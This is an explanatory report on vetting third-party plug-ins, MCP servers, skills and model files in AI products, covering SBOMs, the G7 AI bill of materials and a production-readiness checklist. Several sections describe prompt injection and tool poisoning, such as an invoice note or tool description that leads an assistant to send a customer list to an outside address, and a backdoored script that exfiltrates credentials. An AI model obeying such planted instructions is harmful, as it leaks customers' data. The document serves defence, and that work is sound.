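# Security vetting of third-party plug-ins and open-source extensions in AI products

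## Third-party extensions in AI products and how they run

AI products such as chatbots, coding assistants and office agents consist of a language model and the software around it. The vendors of these products write only part of that software. Third parties supply the rest: libraries of reusable code, connectors to services such as email or accounting, and written instructions that an AI agent follows to do a task. An extension, or plug-in, is any third-party part that adds a function to the product, which is called the host product.

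Security vetting means using evidence to decide whether people may use an extension, which version they may use and what access it gets. Four parties are involved in that decision. The vendor makes the host product and sets the rules for extensions inside it. The publisher writes and releases the extension. The marketplace is a catalogue from which users install extensions, and is called a registry if it mainly serves software clients that fetch packages automatically. The customer is the person or organisation that uses the product, and in an organisation an administrator often chooses for everyone. According to Anthropic's documentation, on the business plans of its assistant, Claude, an owner adds a connector for the whole organisation and each member then signs in to it with a personal account.

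One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic sells Claude, runs a directory of connectors for it, and released some of the first connectors itself. It has verified some of the connectors in the directory, while others are community connectors. Customers can also bypass the directory by entering a connector's web address, which connects Claude to a service that Anthropic has not verified.

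### Five kinds of extension

Third-party components enter an AI product as software packages, MCP servers (programs or services that give a model tools), skills (folders of instructions for an agent), editor extensions and model files. The table lists local and remote MCP servers separately because they run in different places.

| Kind | Usual publisher | How it gets in | Where it runs | Whose permissions it uses |
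|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software package | Open-source volunteers or companies | The vendor's developers add it while building the product | Inside the product | The product's |
| Local MCP server | Companies or individual developers | The user or an administrator adds it to the host product | On the user's computer | The user's account on that computer |
| Remote MCP server | Often the company behind the connected service | The user or an administrator enters its address, and the user signs in | On the publisher's servers | Whatever access the user granted at sign-in |
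| Skill | Anyone | The user copies a folder to where the agent looks for skills | Inside the agent's session | The session's |
| Editor extension | Companies or individual developers | The developer installs it from the editor's marketplace | Inside the editor | The developer's account |
| Model file | AI laboratories, universities, individuals | The vendor or customer downloads it | Inside the program that loads it | That program's |

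Developers download software packages from registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package that other software needs in order to run is called a dependency. Most packages have dependencies of their own, which are called transitive dependencies of the product. Customers do not install these packages themselves and rarely see their names.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server might offer one tool that searches a mailbox and another that creates a file. According to the Model Context Protocol guide to local servers, the user only has to add a few lines to a settings file in Claude's desktop app, naming an npm package and the folders it may use. The app then starts the server at every launch, and one of the settings automatically confirms the package's installation. The server runs with the permissions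 of the user's account, so it could perform any file operation the user could. The app passes the list of folders to the server as an instruction, so the limit holds only if the server's own code enforces it.

According to a security page for the Model Context Protocol, once the host product starts a malicious local server, that server can run whatever code its publisher wrote. The channel between the two programs is not a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach), so anyone who wants isolation has to add it.

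Remote servers run on someone else's machines and cannot directly access the user's files. According to Cloudflare, remote connections use OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one service to act on their account at another without sharing the password. Depending on what the user approves, the server's tools may read, change or delete data in that account.

A skill is the simplest of the five to make. It is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions for a task. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the user installs a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks, and the skill then works with the command line, files, network connections and credentials that the agent already has. The access that an extension inherits from the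 session or user account in which it runs is called its ambient authority.

Editor extensions add functions to code editors, many of which now include an AI assistant. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares them with browser extensions, npm packages, MCP servers and skills. Of the five, only browser extensions run in a sandbox. The other four get full code execution, although this is truer of local MCP servers than of remote ones. Liu and colleagues rated the vetting of editor extensions as moderate and that of npm packages, MCP servers and skills as minimal.

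A model file contains a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A vendor may download such a file and build a product on it. Some file formats can carry code as well as weights, and this code runs when a program opens the file, with the same access as that program.

A single installation can combine several kinds of extension. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts plug-ins that may contain skills, scripts, settings for MCP servers, and commands that run automatically at the start of every session. Red Hat, the open-source software company, points out that users consent once, when they install the bundle, and don't approve any of its parts individually.

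### From ChatGPT plugins to skills

OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT on March 23, 2023, with twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The companies ran the services, and OpenAI placed a description of each enabled plugin in the text that the model received. OpenAI has since deprecated the feature. In November 2024 Anthropic released MCP, a standard meant to replace separate custom connections to every data source (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Anthropic added skills to Claude in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December, when MCP moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Use then grew quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from more than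 90 million in November 2025. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of the number of developers. Tool calls are a closer measure of use, and those through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level by August (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*, 2026). For skills, Pandey and colleagues cite a count of 15,082 on one marketplace in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. By March 2026 a wider search of three platforms and GitHub had found 238,180. Different teams made these counts, and some of the increase may reflect more thorough searching.

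### One request, step by step

Suppose a company has connected an AI assistant to its accounting system through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, and a bookkeeper asks the assistant which of last month's invoices are still unpaid. Under the MCP specification, the request would go roughly as follows.

1. The host product asks the server for its tools. For each tool the server returns a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and the inputs that the tool expects. The host product passes these to the model. Outside text has now reached the model, possibly before the bookkeeper has typed anything.
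2. The model reads the bookkeeper's question alongside the descriptions and chooses a tool, say one that searches invoices. It does not run the tool. It produces a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the inputs, such as the month and the word "unpaid".
3. The host product decides whether to make the call. It can show the inputs to the bookkeeper and ask for approval. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call, but this is a recommendation and a vendor can leave it out.
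4. The host product sends the call to the server, and outside code acts on it. With a remote server this happens on the publisher's machines. With a local server it happens on the bookkeeper's own computer, where the publisher's code has been running since the host product started it.
5. The server returns a result, and the host product adds it to the model's context, meaning the text from which the model works. This is the second point at which outside text reaches the model. The server can also reply that it needs something more, such as a confirmation, in which case the host product repeats the call with the user's answer attached.
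6. The model answers the bookkeeper or calls another tool. If it calls another, the first result can influence what it does next.

Real requests often go through this loop several times. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of a traveller who types a few words and gets a full itinerary. The assistant uses multiple tools and services to look up the traveller's location, the nearest international airport, visa requirements and flights.

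The first and fifth steps create a problem that ordinary software does not have in this form. A language model receives both instructions and data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A prompt injection attack exploits this by placing text where a model will read it and follow it as an instruction. In the bookkeeper's case, a supplier could write a sentence in an invoice's notes field telling the assistant to send the customer list to an outside address. This can happen even if the server's publisher is honest and its code has no faults, because the server only delivers the supplier's text. A dishonest publisher could put a similar sentence in the tool's description, where the model would read it even if nobody used the tool.

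When OpenAI launched plugins in 2023, it reported that its testers had found ways for plugins released without safeguards to perform prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. Under the MCP specification, host products must treat a tool's annotations, which are optional labels about its behaviour, as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and they should check results before passing them to the model. The specification leaves vendors to decide how to recognise a harmful sentence in a result. Since July 2026, calls to remote servers have also carried the tool's name in a header, outside the message body. A network gateway can use that header to authorise calls (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026). This gives customers a practical place to block a tool by name, though the name is no evidence of what the tool's code does.

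Skills run differently, in three stages described by Agent Skills, the standard's website. When the agent starts, it loads only the name and description of each skill. If a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the full instructions. It then follows them, and may open other files or run scripts from the skill's folder. Outside text therefore also reaches the model twice, but the second time it arrives as instructions the agent is supposed to follow, so an attacker who writes a skill does not need to disguise an instruction as data.

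The scripts raise a separate difficulty because the model may run outside code that it has never read. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for filling in PDF forms, which includes a program that extracts the form's fields. Claude can run that program without loading its code into context, which saves time and makes the result more consistent. Anthropic advises users to install skills from trusted sources and to audit the files before using a skill from a less trusted one.

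### Backdoors, vulnerabilities, excess access and unfinished work

An extension can be unsafe for four quite different reasons, and discussions of AI security often run them together.

A backdoor is a deliberately hidden means of access or control. In Red Hat's example, a few lines added to a plug-in's script read a credentials file, encode it and attach it to the address of a usage-statistics service. The change looks like a routine logging change to a hurried reviewer.

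A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. The NSA cites one in MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test their MCP servers. The program accepted input without verifying it, so an attacker could send a crafted message that made it run code the attacker chose. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

An extension has excess access when it can reach more than its task requires, even if it contains no malicious code or bugs. The NSA gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, which could read and write in both private and public repositories once users gave it blanket permission to act for them. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private material into public view. GitHub's remote server now has a read-only setting, so customers who only need to look things up can withhold write access.

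An unfinished extension may work in a demonstration but lack what real use requires. The NSA describes a simple weather server that a developer might deploy without restrictions, and that someone later adapts to handle sensitive information about the people or equipment at a location. Nobody planted malicious code in the server, and it may have been good enough for public weather data.

These categories can overlap, and the code alone does not always show which one applies. A missing input check looks the same whether a publisher forgot it or left it out on purpose. Liu and colleagues scanned 31,132 skills and found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of them, but they used that word for malicious code, careless code and risky patterns alike because their scanner could not reliably tell these apart. In 5.2% of the skills, they found patterns that they considered strong signs of malicious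 intent. The highest rate of "vulnerabilities", 67.4%, was among skills for security testing, many of which look dangerous because of their purpose. The 26.1% is therefore best read as the share of skills that deserve a closer look, not the share that is malicious. Pandey and colleagues scored intent and access separately and found far more skills with consequential access than with signs of malice.

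Every extension needs four separate checks. To look for a backdoor, reviewers compare what the code and instructions do with the stated purpose, and ask about anything the purpose does not explain. To find vulnerabilities, they check for known flaws in the exact version and test how the extension handles hostile input. They also determine the fewest permissions the extension needs to work. Finally, they assess whether it is finished by looking at factors such as maintenance, logging and access controls, many of which they cannot judge from the code alone.

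The answers also lead to different actions. A customer can update an extension that has a vulnerability, narrow the permissions of one with too much access, and keep an unfinished one away from real data until it is finished. If the customer finds a backdoor, they have to remove the extension, replace any credentials it could have reached, and find out whether the publisher planted the backdoor or an attacker had taken over the publisher's account. Until they know, they can't rely on a new version from the same source to fix the problem.

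## Why vendors and customers cannot see what is inside

All four checks need information about the extension, and often neither the vendor nor the customer has enough of it. Security visibility means knowing which components and versions a product uses, what they do, what they can access and when they change. The vendor and the customer each know different parts of this.

| Question | What the vendor can find out | What the customer can find out |
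|---|---|---|
| What is present? | The packages built into the product, but not what customers add later | The extensions its own staff add, if it keeps track, but rarely the packages inside the product |
| Which version? | The exact versions in each release | The versions of the product and of local extensions |
| What does it do? | A good deal about open-source parts, by reading and testing them | Something about skills and local servers, by reading the files and watching them run |
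| What can it reach? | The kinds of access the product makes possible | The accounts, folders and data that it actually connected |
| When does it change? | Changes that come with its own releases | Changes to local files, if it compares them over time |

Customers usually know the most about what a plug-in can access. A vendor can say that an accounting connector reads invoices, but only the customer knows that the bookkeeper's account can also open the payroll records. When code runs on a remote server, the publisher may be the only one who knows which version is running.

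### Six causes of missing information

Transitive dependencies affect all software because a developer's package manager installs them automatically. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) counted them for a reference set of projects with documented production use. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and their dependencies add 11,508 packages with another 309 million lines. The real total is higher because the count left out the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++. A vendor with the right tools can list these packages but can't realistically review them all. The customer normally receives only the finished product.

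When a plug-in runs on a remote server, the vendor and the customer receive only the server's responses, not the program, so they cannot scan it or check whether it is the same program as yesterday. The publisher can replace it between two requests. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live MCP servers over the internet because registry data is not a reliable guide to how secure a running server is. Testing from outside reveals only how the server responded to those particular tests.

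A tool's description, written in ordinary language, can change how an AI assistant behaves. Conventional package scanners look up a package's name and version in a database of known vulnerabilities, or search its code for suspicious patterns. Neither method checks what the description tells the model to do. Suppose two releases of an invoice tool have identical code, but the newer description tells the model to use the tool before every payment. The assistant now behaves differently, but a code scanner finds nothing new. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that reviewers of an MCP server need to see both the installed component and the authority its descriptions present to the agent.

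Employees also add extensions without telling anyone. They can add a skill by copying its folder, without an installer, so a company's record of installed programs may not change. Extensions are also hard to find because products organise them differently. According to *@skills* (2026), Claude Code's desktop application lists plug-ins with a count of the skills inside each, OpenAI's Codex lists plug-ins and skills side by side, and the code editor Cursor has seven separate categories. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found no standard name for the file that lists an application's MCP servers. The most common name, mcp.json, appeared in only 30.7% of the code repositories that used such a file, so an administrator who searched for that name alone would miss most of them.

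Other components arrive only while the product runs. Tool descriptions reach the host product only when it connects to a server, as *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) notes, so an inventory made when the vendor built the product cannot include them. Similarly, if a settings file names a package without an exact version, a user's computer may download a release that did not exist when the vendor tested the product.

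Finally, some vendors know what is in their products and do not tell customers. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and foreign partner agencies, asks vendors to distinguish between information they do not have and information they are withholding. It says customers should have a way to ask about withheld security information and may treat a list as incomplete if the vendor holds back essential details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) gives more equal information between buyers and sellers as one reason to list the parts of AI systems. Buyers who can't see those parts cannot favor the vendor that chose them more carefully.

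### How an SBOM is made and used

The usual remedy is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software.

1. The vendor's developers write a manifest, a file that names the packages they have chosen and often allows a range of versions for each. The package manager selects exact versions, including those of transitive dependencies, and records them in a second file called a lockfile.
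2. An SBOM tool reads the lockfile and writes an entry for each package with its name, version and a standard identifier. It may add a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The tool also records which package depends on which.
3. The vendor saves the list in one of two common formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, and gives it to the customer with the release. Each new release needs a new SBOM.
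4. The customer loads the list into software that compares every entry with databases of known vulnerabilities. When someone reports a new vulnerability, the customer searches its stored SBOMs for the affected package.
5. The vendor can then send an advisory stating whether the vulnerability actually affects the product. A product may contain a flawed package without using the flawed part, and the advisory saves the customer from an unnecessary emergency update.

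Tools can also generate an SBOM from the finished program. The result may differ from one based on source code, because building a program can add components or leave them out.

CISA and its partners published their minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) on July 29, 2026, to replace a US list from 2021. Nine of the 17 data fields describe the SBOM itself: its author, the author's signature, its version, its timestamp, the name and version of its format, the name and version of the tool used to generate it, and the stage of development at which the author generated it. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash value, hash algorithm and dependency relationships. The guidance adds six practices covering corrections, completeness, delivery, unknown information, frequency and machine-readable formats. It creates no new legal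 requirements.

The biggest change for security is that the new list covers all components, including transitive dependencies, while the 2021 list covered only top-level dependencies. The new list also lets authors leave out files that are not code, although they may include ones that matter for security, such as configuration files. A skill's instructions are a text file, so a vendor could arguably omit them and still follow the guidance. None of the 17 fields records what a component does or which data it can access.

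### The G7's SBOM for AI

On May 12, 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a further set of minimum elements for AI systems. According to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the French cybersecurity agency, the Italian and German agencies led the negotiations. The elements are voluntary, and the G7 agencies intend vendors to use them in addition to an ordinary SBOM. There are 50 elements in seven groups, or clusters:

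- Metadata (10 elements) describes the SBOM itself, such as its author, date and generating tool, and also records the relationships between components.
- System level properties (9) cover the whole product, including its components, producer, version, data flows and intended use.
- Models (13) include each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, training methods and known limitations.
- Dataset properties (10) include where each dataset came from, what it contains, how sensitive it is and under what licence people may use it.
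- Infrastructure (2) lists the software needed to run the system and links to a separate list of its hardware.
- Security properties (4) cover protective measures, compliance with standards, the producer's security policy and links to information about known vulnerabilities.
- Key performance indicators (2) cover security measurements and operational ones such as uptime.

MCP servers, skills and tool descriptions have no elements of their own in either the G7 text or the general list from July, so a vendor would have to fit them into broader ones. The system components element gives "other software tools and components" as an example, and the infrastructure software element includes "tools used by the AI system". A remote MCP server might instead belong under system data flow, which covers the interfaces of external services. All three are reasonable places for it, so two vendors could follow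 the guidance and record the same server differently, which would make it hard for a customer's software to find it in both lists.

Tool descriptions fit even less well. They are neither models nor datasets, and a vendor that lists an MCP server as a software component has no particular reason to copy its descriptions into the entry. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, which would have helped customers judge the possible damage from a compromise. It recognised the subject's importance but left the element out, noting that jurisdictions may address it differently.

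### An example inventory

Suppose a vendor sells a customer-support assistant. The assistant uses a model hosted by another company and a smaller model that the vendor downloaded to sort incoming messages. Its developers chose forty software packages directly. It also has five skills and three MCP servers. Two of the servers run on the vendor's computers, and the third is remote and gives access to an order system.

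That makes fifty parts, but the forty packages have dependencies of their own. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) examined SBOMs for 10,000 popular open-source projects. The JavaScript projects averaged 1,143 dependencies, about 1,024 of them transitive. At that ratio, forty direct packages would bring in about 340 more. The Python projects typically had two to three times as many transitive dependencies as direct ones, so at their ratio the forty would bring in roughly 80 to 120 instead.

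The table assumes that the vendor has made an accurate SBOM, filled in both sets of minimum elements, and pinned each local MCP server to an exact version.

| Part | What is present? | Which version? | What does it do? | What can it reach? | When does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes | The provider's version name, but no hash | In outline | Partly, from the data flows | Only if the provider announces it |
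| 40 direct packages | Yes | Yes | No | No | With each product release |
| Transitive dependencies | Yes | Yes | No | No | With each product release |
| 2 local MCP servers | Yes, as software | Yes | No | Partly, from the data flows | With each product release |
| 1 remote MCP server | Yes, as an external service | Only if the publisher provides it | No | Partly, from the data flows | No |
| 5 skills | Only if the vendor lists them | Only if the publisher provides it | No | No | Only if the vendor records hashes |
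| 1 downloaded model | Yes | Yes, with a hash | In outline | No | With each product release |

The SBOM is most useful for the packages, since the vendor can check their names and versions against known vulnerabilities. It is much less useful for the remote server and the skills. For example, it might record that customer messages go to the order system, but not that the account used to sign in there can also issue refunds.

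The vendor can fill many of these gaps by keeping its own inventory. For each MCP server, it would save the complete tool descriptions, the account the server uses, and that account's permissions. For each skill, it would save a hash of every file in the folder. It would then regularly compare these records with the current versions. This comparison is especially important for the remote server because the official MCP registry keeps no record of tool definitions. The comparison would catch a changed description, but not a change in the server's code that left the description the same.

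Several research teams have proposed formats for this extra information. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) adds each skill to a CycloneDX file, with its hash, declared permissions, dependencies and known vulnerabilities. *MCP Pitfall Lab* proposes a record of each MCP server's tool descriptions, inputs and approval steps. *AgentFlow* (2026) comes closest to recording access. It analyses an agent's source code to list which agents can use which tools, and which resources those tools use. This requires source code, which neither the vendor nor the customer has for a typical remote server.

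A skill may declare that it only reads files, but it runs with all of its session's permissions, so it can do more unless something else stops it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a broader list that would include system prompts (the standing instructions a vendor gives a model) and the initial contents of an agent's memory. In April 2026, this list was still a concept, with no working tool or agreed standard.

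### How accurate SBOMs are

Real SBOMs are often much less complete than the one in the example. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used SBOM tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They installed each project's dependencies afresh, used the resulting lockfile as the correct list of packages, and calculated what share of that list each tool reported.

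| Tool | JavaScript packages reported | Rust packages reported |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The low JavaScript figures mostly come from a disagreement about whether the list should include development dependencies, the packages that developers use only to build and test their software. These packages do not end up in the finished product. In one project, Syft reported none of the 4,930 development dependencies but all 2,249 packages that the product needed to run, so the low figures do not mean that Syft misses more than half of a running product. A vendor still needs to know about development dependencies because they run on its own computers and attackers have targeted them before.

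When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. A customer who received one might think the product had no outside components. The tools also disagreed about the name of a modified version of react-dom, which one project used under the original name. Two tools reported the original name and the third reported the modified version's own name, so a search for either would miss the package in some of the lists. None of the tools named the supplier of any package, and only cdxgen recorded hashes, which the July guidance now lists as a minimum element.

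GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, can generate SBOMs automatically. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that these SBOMs often listed more components than those from other tools, and could be matched to more known vulnerabilities in nearly all of the ten programming languages they studied. But none of the 10,000 SBOMs named a supplier, and only 29.9% of those for Python projects and 41.4% of those for Java projects gave a version for every direct dependency. When a package has no version, GitHub's tool leaves out everything that package depends on, so one missing version can hide many packages. The Python result is especially relevant to AI products because so many of them use Python libraries.

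Better tools would solve only part of this problem. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that 74.4% of the dependent packages it detected had no explicit version in the source repository, so tools had no version to copy. Every tool in that study was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences.

An SBOM may also list the right packages but not how they depend on each other. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, analysed 77,092 SBOMs from public code repositories and found that 52.9% lacked dependency relationships. One automated project from 2022 helped produce nearly half of the files, but even excluding those files, the figure was 42.3%.

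The missing relationships can lead customers to ignore serious vulnerabilities. Some security software checks whether the main program has a path to a vulnerable package through its dependencies. If it finds none, it may treat the vulnerability as harmless, even though the SBOM may simply omit the path. Zięba-Kozarzewski demonstrated this in a test with 18 SBOMs. The software dismissed 5 of 14 confirmed instances of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited, including one of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library. When the software treated a missing path as unknown, it no longer dismissed them. The test was too small to estimate how often this happens, but it shows how an incomplete SBOM can be worse than none if people trust it too much.

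These results are hard to reconcile with the more optimistic parts of the official guidance. CISA and its partners write that SBOM data has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect it to be accurate. They also want customers to be able to conclude that a vulnerability does not affect them if the SBOM does not list the vulnerable component. That goal is sensible, but customers should not yet draw that conclusion without first knowing which tool the vendor used, whether it had a lockfile and whether it left out development dependencies.

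### Whether SBOMs are worth having

Another fair criticism of SBOMs, besides their errors, is that few organisations use them. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) found that producing and delivering SBOMs was among the security tasks that software organisations had adopted least. Its interviews indicated that organisations were not yet using the SBOMs they received, and that some people may still have seen the task as a compliance checkbox. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) argues that developers use SBOMs extensively, but agrees that customers often don't know what to do with them. New laws may increase production without fixing this. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs mandatory for many products from December 2027, but a vendor could comply even if its customers never used them.

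The main reply is that SBOMs save time after an incident. When attackers compromise a popular package, as happened with LiteLLM, a library that connects products to language models, every company that might use it needs to know which of its systems contain the affected version. Without an inventory, someone has to ask each team and vendor, many of whom will have to investigate before answering. With stored SBOMs, the company can search for the package immediately. CISA and its partners state that this significantly improves response times, and ANSSI makes a similar claim about SBOMs for AI. The claim is plausible because searching a database is faster than questioning dozens of suppliers, but neither source measures the time saved.

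Even an imperfect SBOM can provide this benefit. If the company finds the affected version in an SBOM, it can start work on that system at once. If it finds nothing, it still has to check the systems whose SBOMs are old, incomplete or missing.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI is not enough by itself and recommends linking it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Such links work reasonably well for ordinary packages. For MCP servers there may be nothing to link to, since *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* found no vulnerability database that covers them. A company whose support assistant uses a remote MCP server would have to learn of a problem from the publisher or the press, then search its inventory for the server's name and address.

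## Judging whether an extension is ready for production

A good inventory lists the extensions a company has, but the company still has to decide which ones to rely on. An extension is ready for production if it is fit for real users and real data. Its code has to work, someone has to maintain it, and there must be a record of what it does and a way to turn it off. The judgement applies only to a specific version and use. For example, a currency converter that nobody maintains may be good enough for an internal presentation but not for payroll.

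Popularity is weak evidence that an extension is ready for production. GitHub users can star a project without running it, and TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* found little correlation between an MCP server's stars and its security issues. A successful demonstration is better evidence because it shows that the extension has worked at least once. But a demonstration usually involves one user, tidy input and a developer who can restart the program. In production, many people use the extension at once, passwords expire and some of the input may come from an attacker.

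An extension may also have no known flaws only because nobody has looked. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and found 116 entries, only 35 of which directly concerned open-source MCP servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed a curated set of 24 validated vulnerabilities, 14 of them critical. There are many thousands of MCP servers, so a clean search result mostly means nobody has reported a problem.

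### Why examples and previews reach production

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project maintains seven reference servers, small programs that show developers how the protocol works. According to the repository's README, they are educational examples, "not ... production-ready solutions", and developers should work out their own safeguards. The project has archived 13 others, including servers for GitHub, Slack and PostgreSQL databases, and no longer maintains them. According to the MCP website, they are available for historical reference only.

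People use the reference servers for real work partly because they come from the protocol's own developers, which looks like a guarantee of quality. Some catalogues reinforce that impression. Greptile's *Model Context Protocol Servers* describes their code as "production-ready". AgentWiki's *MCP Servers* cites the repository's 82,000 stars and advertises "production-ready integrations" for GitHub and Slack, although the project has archived both servers.

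Developers may also use an extension that isn't ready for production because its setup example is easy to copy. In April 2026, the README's examples for Claude's desktop app still launched the archived GitHub and PostgreSQL servers, without specifying a version. A developer who followed the GitHub example would have given an access token to unmaintained code. The warning is on the same page, but people who get the settings from a colleague or a chatbot may not see it.

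The NSA warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers and recommends supported projects. It then refers readers to the MCP project's list of reference implementations to find reliable integrations. The project's own warning contradicts that referral, and customers should follow the warning.

Preview releases reach production more gradually. A publisher offers an early version for testing, a team builds a pilot on it, and the pilot gains users until other work depends on it. Often nobody has set a date for deciding whether to continue. A team can sometimes recognize an early release by its version number. Under Semantic Versioning, a widely used numbering convention, a version that starts with zero is still in initial development, and its publisher may change anything at any time.

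### How ready MCP servers are

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of open-source MCP servers in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*. They collected 1,899 servers in March 2025, four months after MCP's release. To exclude toy projects, they dropped those with fewer than ten stars, so their results describe the remaining 583.

A general code-analysis tool found at least one vulnerability in 42 of the 583 servers, or 7.2%. Half of those had passwords, access keys or other credentials written into their files. The tool found none in the servers that companies maintain for their own platforms. It found serious "code smells", signs that code will be hard to maintain, in 66% of the servers, and 14.4% contained bugs.

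The researchers also looked for tool poisoning, meaning harmful instructions in a tool's description. This required installing each server by hand, so they sampled 83 and could scan 73. They reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of those, or about four servers. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. During setup they noticed problems that the scanner had missed. One server needed access to the user's whole disk to read Apple Notes, and another had automatic approval switched on for sensitive operations.

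The maintenance results were mixed. The median server received 5.5 code changes a week, compared with 2.5 for open-source projects generally, and Hasan and colleagues consider this promising. But the median number of contributors was only two, the same as for machine-learning projects, compared with 41 for established open-source projects, which were much older. With so few contributors, even a busy project can stop abruptly if one of them leaves.

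Four later studies measured MCP servers in other ways. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected projects from six marketplaces. TrendAI used AI agents to search source code for flaws, and *Exposed by Design* tested live servers over the internet. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is a census of the wider MCP ecosystem.

| Study | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
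| *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* | 8,401 projects | More than half were low-value or abandoned |
| TrendAI | 9,695 servers | 23.3% had security issues beyond missing authentication |
| *Exposed by Design* | Live servers on the internet | 91.8% of those audited did not use OAuth, and 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within about 72 hours |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | 21,643 servers | One scanned server in nine had an unauthenticated surface, and about 7.6% had a high-severity problem |

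The studies used different samples and methods, so these figures do not show that MCP servers became less safe between 2025 and 2026. TrendAI's figure may also include many false alarms. In the underlying scan, described in Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, one AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities and a second pass kept just over 15,000. When the researchers gave a random 2,287 of those to a different model, it accepted only 438, or 19%.

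The two authentication figures also measure different things. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so 91.8% is not the share that anyone can use. The disappearing servers are more directly relevant to production, because a customer whose work depended on one would have lost the service within three days, even if the server had only moved to a new address.

### The assessment in order

The reviewer first chooses an exact version, since findings about one release may not apply to the next. The reviewer then starts with the questions that are quickest to answer, so that an unsuitable extension is rejected before anyone spends days testing it.

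1. Purpose and owner. The reviewer writes down what the extension is for and what data it will handle, confirms who publishes it, and names an employee who will be responsible for it. Approval stops if the publisher's identity is unclear or no employee will take responsibility.

2. Maintenance and support. Good evidence includes recent releases, answers to users' problems, a stated support period and at least two people who can publish a fix. Having only one maintainer calls for a backup plan. An archived project should not handle real data unless the company is prepared to maintain the code itself.

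3. Security policy and response to reported flaws. The project should give researchers a private way to report vulnerabilities. Red Hat also recommends a written incident plan that covers withdrawing bad releases and notifying users. The reviewer then picks a past report and checks how long the fix took. If there are no past reports, this check provides no evidence either way. An unfixed serious flaw that affects the planned use stops approval.

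4. Code and dependency review. The NSA advises organisations with a code audit process to apply its strictest version to MCP servers. Reviewers start with code that handles credentials, opens network connections or runs commands, then check the exact dependencies for known vulnerabilities. Red Hat recommends that a second person approve every change and that projects test their own promises. For example, a plug-in that supposedly never uses the network should have a test that fails if it does. Provenance can help to show that the published file came from the reviewed source. Approval stops if the extension's purpose does not explain what the code does, or if part of the program has no available source.

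5. Authentication and secrets. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely. The reviewer tries to connect without credentials, then tries to change a record from a read-only account. Both attempts should fail. The reviewer also checks where the extension stores its keys and whether an administrator can revoke them. A server that gives private data to anonymous callers does not pass, and neither does one with working keys in its published code.

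6. Logging. The reviewer makes a request and then tries to reconstruct it from the logs: who asked, which tool ran, with what inputs and what changed. Logs should also record failed attempts to gain access, but never passwords. If the extension can change important records and neither it nor the surrounding software logs those changes, approval stops.

7. Failure and rollback. The reviewer disconnects the extension during a request and checks that the user sees an error. The next test is a repeated request. The NSA notes that MCP does not itself ensure that repeating an operation has the same effect as doing it once, so a retry after a lost connection could issue a refund twice. Finally, the team disables the extension and restores the previous version. Approval stops if it cannot do this quickly enough for the planned use, or if retries duplicate actions that nobody can undo.

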